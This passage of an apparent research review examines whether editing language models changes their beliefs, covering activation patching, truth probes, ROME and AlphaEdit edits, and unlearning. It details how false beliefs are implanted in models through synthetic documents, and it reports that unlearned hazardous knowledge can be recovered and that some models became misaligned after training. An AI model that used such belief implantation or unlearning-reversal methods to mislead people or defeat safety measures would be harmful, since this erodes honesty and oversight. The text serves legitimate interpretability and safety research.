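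One example is a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always x. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Copying along the direction halfway between the first two numbers has the same effect on the output. The runs differ by 4 in the first number and 0 in the second, so this copy adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the second number is 0 on every ordinary input.

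In GPT-2, removing the disconnected part of the direction reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Copying only the disconnected part had no effect, as the mathematics guarantees. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed the same checks. It reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after they removed the part that the main later components didn't read.

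The problem also arises with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and copying the layer's whole activation did almost nothing. Someone who saw only the changed answer could wrongly conclude that they had found where the model stores the tower's location.

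### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that useful directions will often overlap with the part of the activation that later steps discard, because nothing in training keeps the two apart. They consider this overlap a normal result of how networks encode information.

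Wu and colleagues support this with the tiny network's third number, which both sides agree carries the signal. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this vector raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject a good direction. But this calculation omits a step in the original code, which rescales the vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling and say it would make the problem worse, but it actually brings the output to exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because this network has only one output and every direction that affects it has the same connected part after rescaling. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the check works, though their general point about overlap still holds.

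Wu and colleagues also point out that editing the direction in GPT-2 made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases. They routinely see much higher success rates in their own work, so they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component is important if editing it removes almost half of the correct name's lead, even if that edit rarely changes the answer by itself.

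Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole activation, with the best approximation for small changes. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. If the approximation holds for the GPT-2 result, the rest of the layer's activation must have raised the lead by about 55%.

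Whether a method finds such a part depends largely on what its training rewards. Many methods train a direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours directions with exaggerated effects. In one small model that judged film reviews, copying along a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Across 14 models, this removed most of the excess effect at the last step before the output.

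A large effect from a trained direction is poor evidence that the model normally uses that direction, though a particular dormant pathway may or may not be a real part of how the model works. Researchers should also report the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no training.

That comparison also has a weakness, because finding no effect from the whole layer is another null result. The layer might contain two parts that both carry the names' order and whose effects cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this describes the mathematics equally well, but think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Their result with random weights supports this view, since training can't have put a meaningful pair in those weights.

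### Harmless changes and dormant behaviour

A model's behavioural null space is the set of internal changes that leave its outputs the same. The name comes from linear algebra, where the null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero. The behavioural null space includes coordinate changes and changes to numbers that no later step uses. The term can be misleading unless researchers say whether the outputs stay the same for all inputs or only for the ones they tested.

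Some edits can't affect the model's output on any input. A feedforward layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers, then uses a matrix to reduce them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the original activation can't affect the output. But when Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8, they found no direction that every later component discarded. An edit there that has no visible effect is therefore less likely to be of this kind.

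A dormant direction can also appear to have no effect on the output. In the tiny network, adding 100 to the first number never changes the output. Copying the second number from one ordinary run to another doesn't change it either, because the second number is 0 in every ordinary run. But setting the second number to 1 raises the output by 2.

A weight edit could add a connection to that dormant number that affects the output only on rare inputs. Suppose it sets the second number to the amount by which x exceeds 10. The network then behaves as before for every input up to 10, but an input of 12 gives 2 × 2 + 12 = 16. Tests on small inputs would miss this. Making an edit larger, combining it with other edits and trying unusual inputs can expose dormant behaviour, but they can't prove that there is none. To prove that, a researcher has to show from the weights that no later step can use the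 change.

Tanyel and Ayvaz cite 2026 work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can also push activations outside their normal range and trigger hidden pathways that would otherwise have stayed dormant. The result of such an intervention shows what the model would do in an unusual internal state, but it may reveal little about how the unedited model reaches its answers.

### Which explanations allow for a changed belief

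If the model never used the information, erasing it is unlikely to have changed a belief. The activations met Harding's information condition but not her use condition, and a state that affects nothing doesn't play the role of a belief. But this argument holds only if the model doesn't use the information in any layer or for any task. BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and a state that has no effect on one task may affect another.

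If another copy of the information is enough to produce the same behavior, the belief most likely survives the edit. Most representationalists could say that the model has lost one vehicle but still has another with the same content and a similar role. The case is less clear if the edit rewrites one copy instead of erasing it, because the model would then have one state that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and another that places it in Paris. If different tasks rely on different copies, the edit has changed some of the model's dispositions, and more testing should reveal those changes.

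Accounts of belief differ more sharply when a backup mechanism compensates for the edit. A dispositionalist would say that the belief hasn't changed as long as the backup always gives the same answers. For a representationalist, it depends on how the backup produces them. If it reads a spare copy of the Eiffel Tower's location, the model still stores that fact. If it works out the location from where the Champ de Mars is, the stored belief may be gone.

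The strongest case for a changed belief is an edit that affects behaviour on untested inputs. If the model still answers "Paris" in a quiz but now directs visitors to Rome, even a dispositionalist would agree that its belief has at least partly changed. Researchers who look only at the quiz would report no effect.

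## Experiments that try to change what a model takes to be true

Most of the edits described so far removed or swapped information to find out whether a model used it. Other experiments try to make a model accept a false claim or forget a true one. They are the most direct evidence on whether an edit can change a belief, but a model's answers alone can't show whether the edit worked. Researchers usually use a truth probe as well, so their conclusions depend heavily on what truth probes detect.

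### Finding a direction for truth

To find a truth direction, researchers run labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through a model. They record the activation at the final token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole statement. They then train a linear probe, or simply subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

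w = μ_true − μ_false

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that this simple difference generalised to new topics at least as well as a trained probe. In their steering experiments, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, it also worked better than a trained probe's weights. This fits the distinction between steering vectors and probe weights.

Early truth probes had an embarrassing weakness, which Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out. Probes that worked on ordinary statements failed on the same statements with "not" added. Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, roughly,

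activation = average + t × g + t × p × q

Here g is a general truth direction. The direction q tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not", which could be as simple as whether "Paris" and "France" go together. Suppose g = (1, 0), q = (0, 2) and the average is (0, 0). A probe built from the first two statements in the table has weights (2, 4), and one built from all four has weights (2, 0).

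| Statement | Activation | Probe from the first two | Probe from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe gets every negated statement backwards. If q were only (0, ½), the same method would give a probe that classified all four correctly.

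Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well probes handled negation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depended on the layer. Probes trained on ordinary statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers onwards handled negation well. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and g for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and g was stronger after that. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent structure.

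Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions emerged later for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes generalised poorly to statements that required the model to count or track intermediate results. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction. A probe trained on city facts is reasonable evidence about where the model places the Eiffel Tower, but much weaker evidence about a claim that takes several steps to check.

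A direction that tracks truth well also doesn't necessarily control a model's answers, even when nothing has been edited. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open-weight base models and the versions of them post-trained as assistants. Probes classified negated statements as true or false at or near the maximum score in every model, yet several base models didn't use that information in their answers. Post-training largely corrected the answers. By the middle layers, the correction was located at the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its reply.

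### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Targeted weight edits treat part of a feedforward network as a lookup table. A matrix W receives a list of numbers k, called a key, that identifies the subject of the sentence. It produces a value v = Wk, which later layers can use to supply the answer. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a researcher takes the tower's key k\*, finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes the matrix so that it maps one to the other. ROME does this with

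W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (uᵀk\*)

Multiplying both sides by k\* gives W′k\* = v\*. The added matrix has rank one, so for any key it adds a multiple of the vector v\* − Wk\*, and u determines which multiple. ROME sets u = C⁻¹k\*, where C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys from a large sample of text, because this changes the outputs for those keys as little as possible on average.

Suppose that the tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), and that values have one number for "Paris" and one for "Rome". The original matrix is

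W = [[1, ½], [0, 0]]

It gives both landmarks the value (1, 0), which means Paris. Now the researcher wants the tower to have the value (0, 1). The simplest choice is u = k\*, which ignores other keys and gives

W′ = [[0, ½], [1, 0]]

The edit changes the tower's value to (0, 1). Because the Louvre's key overlaps with the tower's, the edit also changes the Louvre's value to (0.4, 0.6), more than halfway to Rome's.

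AlphaEdit prevents this by projecting the change onto directions at right angles to the keys it needs to protect. If P is that projection and K₀ contains the protected keys, then PK₀ = 0, so

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

for any change Δ. In the example, the direction at right angles to the Louvre's key is (0.8, −0.6). Using it as u gives

W′ = [[0, 1.25], [1, −0.75]]

The tower's value is (0, 1) and the Louvre's is still exactly (1, 0). A real model has far more facts than a matrix has dimensions, so AlphaEdit protects only the directions in which ordinary keys vary most. Small disturbances can therefore build up. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports that after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in a row, Qwen2.5-7B did no better than guessing on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

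The formula guarantees very little about belief, because it only fixes what one matrix produces for one key. Whether the model also concludes that the tower is in Italy depends on what later layers do with the new value. The formula also does not change the answer to "Which famous tower is in Paris?", because the tower's key never appears in that question.

### Old answers that survive a targeted edit

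ROME's designers used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They scrambled the subject of a sentence, restored the original activation at one place, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where restoring the activation helps most. Their paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. Which layer was edited predicted success much better, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing showed no sign of the fact.

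An edit can succeed by adding a strong new signal to the residual stream, and it can do that in many places that never supplied the old answer. A successful edit is therefore no evidence that the researcher found the stored fact or that the old fact is gone.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked directly for the old facts in edited models. They edited three models with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that can change many facts at once. They then trained a single mask to bring back the original answers by setting some of the edited matrix's weights to zero. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights. On edited facts not used to train the mask, the models went from almost always preferring the new answer to preferring the original in 68% to 82% of cases.

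The mask can't have stored the answers to facts it was never trained on, so those answers must have survived in the rest of the model. Holmov and colleagues found that the edits produced an unusually strong signal, and that attention in later layers gave more weight to this signal than to the original information. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer rose from 4.5% for original facts to 87% for facts edited with ROME. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress knowledge rather than overwrite it. The mask failed to bring back the old answer for up to a third of the test facts, so the conclusion may not hold for every edit.

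Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two other methods. After AlphaEdit, the model wrote exactly the new answer 78% of the time. It scored 96% under a common but lenient procedure that gives the model the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each next one. When the researchers asked the edited models to choose between the old answer, the new one and "uncertain", the models chose the new answer much less often than the usual scores suggested.

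Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance". Some of it may instead be damage, since they applied many edits in sequence and long sequences can ruin a model's performance on multiple-choice questions. But a model that goes back to the old answer rather than choosing at random probably still has the old information. An edit like this has changed only some of the dispositions that make up a belief.

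### Implanting 24 false facts

The most thorough comparison of methods is by Slocum and colleagues, whose cake example appeared in the first section. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from easy to very hard to accept:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
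| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. For prompting, another model used this description to write 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence facts. For synthetic document finetuning, they used it to generate articles, textbooks and other training documents.

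Three tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Robustness tests challenged the claim. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim. In a third, they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

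| Method | Used in related tasks | Held up under challenge | Classified as true by a standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

The standard probe was trained on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts. A claim counted as implanted only if the probe classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. Prompting usually achieved this, except with egregious claims. But the same models often stopped asserting the claim as soon as someone challenged it, so the probe's classification can flip even when the claim won't last more than a few turns of conversation. Perhaps the probe detects what is true according to the text so far, rather than what the model would maintain without that text.

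To test whether the finetuned models were only pretending, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the finetuned models mostly kept to their claims. Extra reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

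Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it. This resembles Schwitzgebel's example of Geraldine, who only half believes what she says about her son. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer helped predict which claims would be hard to implant, accounting for around 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

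AlphaEdit was designed to link one short subject to one short object, which may partly explain its poor results. Statements like "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin" don't fit that form well. The researchers tried rewriting each statement in many ways, but the results didn't consistently improve.

The small size of a targeted edit doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training with the change to each matrix limited to rank one, the same restriction as in a single ROME edit. One pass through the documents worked badly, but ten passes implanted the claims strongly. The content of the documents mattered more. When the researchers made the documents more varied without changing their number, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models used the claims much more in related tasks. Part of that gain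 could be recall, because the descriptions on which the documents were based mentioned some of each claim's implications. Still, training on many consequences of a claim seems to change far more of a model's dispositions than training on the claim alone.

### A stricter probe test

A standard probe tests whether an implanted claim looks more like a true statement than a false one. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether any linear probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more topics with nothing implanted. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one.

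The implanted true facts are essential because without them every claim from the synthetic documents would be false, and a probe could succeed by detecting which claims came from those documents. When true facts are also implanted, the probe must separate false implanted claims from true implanted ones as well as from ordinary knowledge.

The probes detected most of the falsehoods. Among claims implanted with documents, they missed all the events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. The later events are weaker evidence of changed belief because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them, so implanting them was closer to adding a belief than to changing one. The three missed earlier events did contradict the training data, so they are the best cases here of a false claim that replaced a true one and that linear probes could not identify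 as false. But the test covered only one layer of one model, and a nonlinear probe might have distinguished these claims from true ones.

The claims that the probes caught are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a claim differently from its other knowledge without disbelieving it. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that one of the probes partly relied on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to their tone. People, too, can often tell which of their beliefs are recent or surprising without believing them any less.

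### Newer experiments with synthetic documents

Later studies broadly confirm that synthetic documents can implant a claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an online report, describes an independent rerun of earlier work with 10,000 documents and a new false claim, again in Llama 3.3 70B. The model generally kept to the claim through three stress tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more cautious, arguing that checking whether finetuning implanted a belief takes essentially the same methods as checking whether any model has a belief, so researchers can't assume the training worked just because it was designed to.

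Implanting a false fact in a model doesn't always change its related beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a small study posted online, used truth probes to track claims that an implanted fact should make more likely. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on bad baking advice, the probability its probe gave to the target claim rose by 0.38, while the average for related claims fell by 0.02. A smaller model did update the related claims, but its probe readings for unrelated claims changed too. In the larger model, training on false facts reduced the average gap between probe readings for true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on a set of maths problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so the false content may not be the cause.

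Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a larger side effect, which they call reality drift. Synthetic documents often mention invented companies and people, and models trained on them started to treat other invented things as real. After training on one set of documents about unusual behaviour by AI systems, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The figure for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. The difference that truth probes measured between real and made-up things also became much smaller.

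A model that has become more credulous in general would also score higher on the implanted claim. Tests of an implanted belief therefore need to include, as controls, false claims that the documents never mentioned. Slocum and colleagues put a masked tag at the start of each document. In tests by Nutter and colleagues, this method removed much of the drift but also weakened the trained behaviour.

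Nutter and colleagues reduced the problem in another way, by training the base model on the documents and then adding the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model. For five false claims in Qwen3-14B, this raised belief from 10 to 82 on a 100-point scale, compared with 93 for ordinary finetuning, and avoided most of the drift. An edit can thus be fairly specific to its target, but researchers have to measure that specificity separately from belief in the target claims.

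In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) implanted false versions of 12 facts in Qwen3.6-27B using two kinds of training data. They generated the first kind by telling a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false, and the second by giving it a coherent story about a world in which the claim was true. They removed these prompts before training. All the finetuned models then asserted the false claims, but a truth probe showed differences between them. Most of the models trained on the second kind of data favoured the false claim, while those trained on the first more often still favoured the true one.

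The probe's reading also predicted how often models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. These were harmful or hostile answers of the kind that sometimes appear after narrow finetuning. Among models trained on the first kind of data, the more strongly the probe still favoured the truth, the more often the model gave such answers (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Coherent stories led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

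This suggests the probe picked up a real difference between models that made the same false assertion. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think a model becomes misaligned because it asserts what it represents as false. The correlation doesn't prove this, because training a model on facts that are harder to implant may also change it more in other ways. The difference also wasn't strictly hidden, since it showed up in the models' answers to other questions.

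The same study shows that different measures can lead to different conclusions about what a model believes. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained models on wrong answers to maths, trivia, cooking and sports questions. The models then wrote wrong answers to new questions, and truth probes became worse at telling those answers from correct ones. But when offered a choice between a wrong answer and the correct one, the models still gave the correct one a higher probability.

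### Unlearning that leaves knowledge behind

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private details or instructions for making weapons. This is the reverse of the Eiffel Tower case, because the model's answers change and the question is whether its internal knowledge also changes.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new readout for each layer of several unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten questions, then tested the readouts on others. Asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John, a model unlearned with a method called NPO answered 2004, but the readout trained on layer 28 recovered the correct year, 2005. The researchers found that supposedly forgotten answers could be recovered in this way on three standard benchmarks.

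They also proved that such a gap is possible in principle. If moving the final state along some direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the probabilities stay the same, however much information the state stores along that direction. As the results on final layers showed, a typical readout has no direction that does this exactly, but it can have directions that nearly do.

A trained readout might still pick up patterns that have little to do with remembering. The best check is to compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the facts and one that certainly still has them. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built both kinds of comparison model from GPT-2 Small and a small Qwen model. Kaleem invented people, gave each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities, and trained models on these facts. Kaleem then made some models unlearn the birthplaces of 48 people by changing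 only their upper layers. Their lower layers gave exactly the same activations as before on every input, so they kept whatever they had encoded about the birthplaces. Kaleem trained other models on data that left out those 48 people.

The models' answers separated the two groups little better than chance, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Linear probes on the upper part of the network scored between 0.81 and 0.91. Relearning also distinguished the suppressed models. Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts should gain little. The suppressed models gained clearly more than models that had never learned the facts.

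The same tests gave conflicting results when applied to real unlearning methods. After unlearning with NPO or another method, RMU, probe results were close to those for models that had never learned the facts. But the unlearned models recovered the forgotten birthplaces faster than those models did, by a modest margin for NPO and a large one for RMU. A probe that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Results also depend on what the probe looks for. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that NPO, RMU and two other methods changed a model's output but left an internal signature of memorised text in place.

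Kaleem also found a sign that can be detected without access to the model's internals. A GPT-2 model that had never been trained on information about a person typically gave that person's real birthplace a probability of about one in 8,000. After unlearning with NPO, the probability was less than one in 100 trillion. Some of this drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had been trained on, but the drop was larger for the people targeted for unlearning. A model with no information about someone would have no basis for avoiding the right city in particular. Unlearning had trained these models to avoid the answer, which is different from lacking the information.

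An interpretationist could say that such a model no longer believes the person was born in Paris, since it never acts on the claim. A representationalist would ask whether anything still uses the information in the lower layers. If nothing does, the information is at most a record from which a belief could return. How easily the belief returns depends on the method. Reisizadeh and colleagues tried training a model so that readouts at several layers could no longer recover the forgotten material. After brief retraining on some news articles, they compared it with a model unlearned with a method designed to resist relearning. Their model scored 61% lower on reproducing the original text, but only 19% lower on knowledge of what the articles said.

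## Criteria for counting an edit as a change of belief

Researchers who implant or erase a fact in a model choose their own measures of success, and those measures can give conflicting results. A truth probe may classify a statement differently after the edit while the model's answers stay the same, or the answers may change while the old fact remains encoded in the weights. To decide whether an edit changed a belief, we need criteria that a researcher could state before the experiment.

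### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when it makes sense to treat a pattern inside a model as a record of what the model believes. They assume that researchers have some method of reading the pattern, such as a probe, and propose four standards, all of which come in degrees:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
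- Coherence: the readings fit together logically and don't depend on wording. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" reads as true, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the pattern, in the way it would draw on a belief, to decide what to write.

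A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it tracks truth, because researchers can check it only on settled facts, where truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein found that early probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements were negated.

A test of coherence would catch that failure, and it doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, many things besides belief are coherent. In a novel that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tower would be in Italy, would not be in Paris, and would be in either Paris or Rome. A probe that tracked what is true in the novel could pass every test of coherence.

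Uniformity is even weaker on its own, since a sentence-length detector works the same way on every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons. If one method works across many subjects, researchers can use it to find out what a model believes about questions nobody has settled. They accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way, and say it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

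To illustrate the criterion of use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model was using that representation. But being used doesn't make something a belief, since a model also uses its instructions and the tone of the conversation. It is also hard to predict what effect a belief should have, because a model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does but may give a different answer.

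Anyone who edits a model has to check all four standards again afterward. The old probe may fail them only because the edit changed the coordinates, as in the rotation example. A probe's flipped reading is worth taking seriously if the probe is still accurate on other facts, its readings also flip for paraphrases and negations of the claim, and changing the reading changes what the model writes.

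### Accuracy and deliberate falsehoods

The accuracy standard can allow for false implants if it applies to the probe as a whole. Applied to each reading, it seems to count against every false implant, since a model that fully accepted the claim would be less accurate than before. Herrmann and Levinstein compare working out what a model believes to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We start by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, which lets us learn enough of the language to discover where the speaker is wrong.

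An editor can train a probe on ordinary facts that the edit didn't change, test it on other such facts, and only then apply it to the implanted claim. If the editor instead includes the implanted claim in the training data, labelled "false", training rewards the probe for detecting any difference between the implanted claim and ordinary knowledge, including differences unrelated to truth.

Another possible criterion is whether the belief is reasonable given what the model has read. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this for most models because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones do. They allow that it might suit models trained on specially made data, where the developer can act like Descartes' demon and feed the model false experiences. Synthetic document finetuning comes close to this. A person who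 had read 40,000 documents in which cakes bake at 450°F might reasonably believe that they do. A targeted weight edit, by contrast, gives the model no evidence for the new claim.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy mainly because true beliefs should help explain what a model does well. By the same reasoning, a false belief should explain particular mistakes. A model that believes the cake claim should write oven software that burns cakes, but do as well as before on tasks that don't involve baking temperatures. If it got worse at everything, damage from the edit would explain this better than a false belief would.

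### Changing what follows and leaving the rest alone

When people change their minds about one thing, they usually change their minds about what follows from it. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) turns this into a test for edits. If an edit makes a model accept "A viper is a vertebrate", the model should also accept "Vipers are vertebrates" and "A viper has a brain". The edit should not change its views on whether vipers are venomous or Chile is a country.

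The models in that study had only about 100 million parameters, and they were inconsistent even before editing. When a model correctly accepted a fact, it got the entailed fact right 86% of the time. But when it rejected an entailed fact, such as that a viper has a brain, it rejected the original fact only 17% of the time. After an edit, the model nearly always gave the intended answer to the edited question and got the entailed facts right about three quarters of the time.

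Edits also changed answers they should not have affected. In a set of facts about people, for example, the researchers might edit which award someone had won and then ask where that person had studied. The best method left 48% of such answers unchanged, compared with 64% for randomly chosen questions. The researchers also reversed the model's verdict on each of 10,444 claims in turn and recorded which other verdicts changed. They could see no reason why these verdicts were connected. The most disruptive 5% of these edits each made at least 211 correct verdicts wrong.

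*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes how an edit can spread to seemingly unrelated facts whose activations are close to those for the edited fact, much as editing the Eiffel Tower's location in the model partly changed the Louvre's in the earlier example. Tests that check only other facts about the same subject often miss these effects.

### Deciding what should follow from an edit

It is often unclear what else a model should believe after an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems, several of which concern this question. Suppose an edit makes a model accept that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The model could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else, and the edit itself doesn't favour any of these conclusions. The right conclusion also depends on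 the model's other beliefs, so a conclusion that seems to show the edit failed may be reasonable.

A typical edit also lacks context. It might supply only "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or evidence. A person told this would want to know who said so and whether someone had moved the tower. Even careful experts may disagree about an edit's consequences. For example, if all we know about a newly discovered species is that it is a vertebrate, it is hard to say how likely it is to be venomous.

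Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents partly avoid these problems because they describe a whole world in which the claim is true. In their example of inverse-cube gravity, the description can specify whether the length of a year also changes. This makes it easier to say what the model should conclude, though the model may then be recalling the conclusion instead of working it out.

The other problems concern whether the model has a belief to revise. A model trained on text by millions of people may simulate many speakers, which would make it unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. The model may also be more like a database, in which case keeping the facts consistent is the developers' job. Ordinary training also doesn't clearly teach a model to update its other views when one changes, so a few training steps on a single sentence may not change any related views.

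A model can express a degree of belief, such as 80% confidence in an answer, by giving the answer a probability of 80% or by writing "I am 80% sure". An edit may change one of these without changing the other, and researchers don't know which better reflects the model's confidence.

### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

To avoid some of these problems, Hase and colleagues (2024) built an artificial dataset that let them calculate exactly what should follow from each edit. They generated sentences about people and things from Wikidata, a public database, and made some facts depend on others, so that where someone studied, for instance, affected what job they were likely to have. They then trained a model with 83 million parameters on these sentences until it had memorised over 90% of 100,000 facts.

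For comparison, they used a Bayesian reasoner, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. It estimates where someone studied by counting sentences:

p(school) = (1 + sentences naming that school) / (number of possible schools + sentences naming any school)

It then estimates the person's job by considering each school in turn:

p(job) = sum over schools of p(job given school) × p(school)

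Suppose there are only two schools, and eight sentences state that Arthur Green studied law and none state that he studied architecture. The probability that he studied architecture is 1/10. The reasoner treats an edit that changes his subject to architecture as many new sentences stating that he studied it. Raising the probability to 95% takes 170 of them, since 171/180 = 0.95. If 80% of architecture graduates and 5% of law graduates become architects, the probability that Green is an architect should rise from 12.5% to about 76%.

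Hase and colleagues edited the language model by finetuning it with rank-one weight changes. They looked in particular at edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, such as someone's job:

| Question | Agreement with the ideal reasoner before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A fact that should change with it | 97% | 1% |
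| The same kinds of fact about someone else | 91% and 98% | 90% and 98% |

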